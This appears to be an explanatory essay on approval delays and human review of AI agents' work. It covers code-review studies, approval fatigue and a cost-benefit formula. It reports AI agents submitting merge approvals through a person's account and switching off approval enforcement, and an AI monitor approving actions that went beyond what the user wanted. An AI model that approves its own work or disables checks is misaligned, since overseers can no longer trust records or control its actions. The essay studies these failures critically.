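When AI speeds up work, a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total time. If a piece of work takes ten days and then waits one day for a second approval, the wait is 9% of the total. If an AI system does the same work in an hour, the wait is 96%, and a competitor that drops the approval finishes 25 times as fast.

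Software development already faces some of this pressure, because AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, write a great deal of code. A developer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, and many projects require someone other than the author to approve it before anyone can merge it into the program.

The London startup Bashi AI required approval for merges into its main code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study by the company's technical lead, examined 263 of these merges in October 2026. All had the required approval, but 71 (27%) relied solely on an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. In some cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent, but nobody had recorded which.

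The agents could also change the approval rule itself, because Manji's account had access to the approval settings. A few days earlier, agents had switched enforcement off for individual merges during security work. The case shows that records can list two approvers when only one person, or possibly no one, has considered the change. It involved one company with a three-person engineering team, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

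Larger studies disagree about whether human checks on AI-written code are getting weaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code in 2025. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period. The pattern looks like reviewers approving AI-written code without really checking it, but the code may simply have improved.

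Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged AI-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, much the same as for human-written code. However, for 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the work to the agent. If that counts as independent review, AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code; if not, it gets less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that AI-written changes often go unreviewed, and that when they are reviewed, other agents often take part.

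These findings can all be true, because more people may be looking at AI-written code while each looks less carefully. None of the studies tested whether competition was the cause.

Frequent requests for approval wear people down. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks users before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and gradually stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Perhaps they were watching its work and stepping in when necessary. That makes sense when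 the agent changes a file they can restore, but once it has sent a payment, it is too late to interrupt.

In auto mode, a second AI model takes over many of the approvals. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. The model still approved 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

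A better response to approval fatigue is to require approval less often. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about eight if the rule covered only irreversible actions, few enough for a person to consider properly. An AI model made these classifications, and about half the actions were in software engineering, so the share may be higher in a bank. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports its argument that requiring manual approval for every action creates friction without necessarily improving safety. That is a reasonable objection to a rule that covers every action, but it doesn't apply to one limited to irreversible actions.

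Competition can also favour safeguards. Bashi AI was preparing for a security audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their documents. But if customers ask only for a record of approvals, they may get one without any real review behind it. A law can impose the same delay on all competitors, though it may not bind foreign ones. Regulators can also back down, as India's central bank did over its payment hold.

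### Where the costs are worth bearing

A simple calculation shows when a delay or an extra approval is worth its cost. Suppose that a share *q* of requests comes from manipulated people and that the procedure stops a share *s* of these. Each successful manipulation causes a loss *L*, and the procedure costs *c* for each honest request. The benefits exceed the costs if

*qsL* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

If one request in 1,000 comes from a manipulated person, the procedure stops half of those, and each honest request costs $5 in lost time, the procedure is worthwhile only if each manipulated request it stops would have caused an average loss of more than about $10,000. A hold would then make sense for a payment of $200,000 but not for one of $50.

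Reversible acts rarely pass this test, because *L* is then only the effort and expense of undoing them. Very frequent acts also tend to fail, because approvers who see hundreds of requests stop checking and *s* falls. Delay and extra approval are therefore most worthwhile for rare, high-stakes and irreversible acts, such as making a large first payment to a new account or giving an AI system control of a power grid.

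Waiting can also do permanent harm. An abortion can't be undone, but a woman also can't get back the weeks of pregnancy that pass while she arranges a second trip, and in that time her options narrow and the price rises. When both acting and waiting can do permanent harm, a quick independent check is better than a fixed delay. If a customer says a payment is for a relative's emergency surgery abroad, the bank can ring the hospital on its published number instead of holding the money until the next day.
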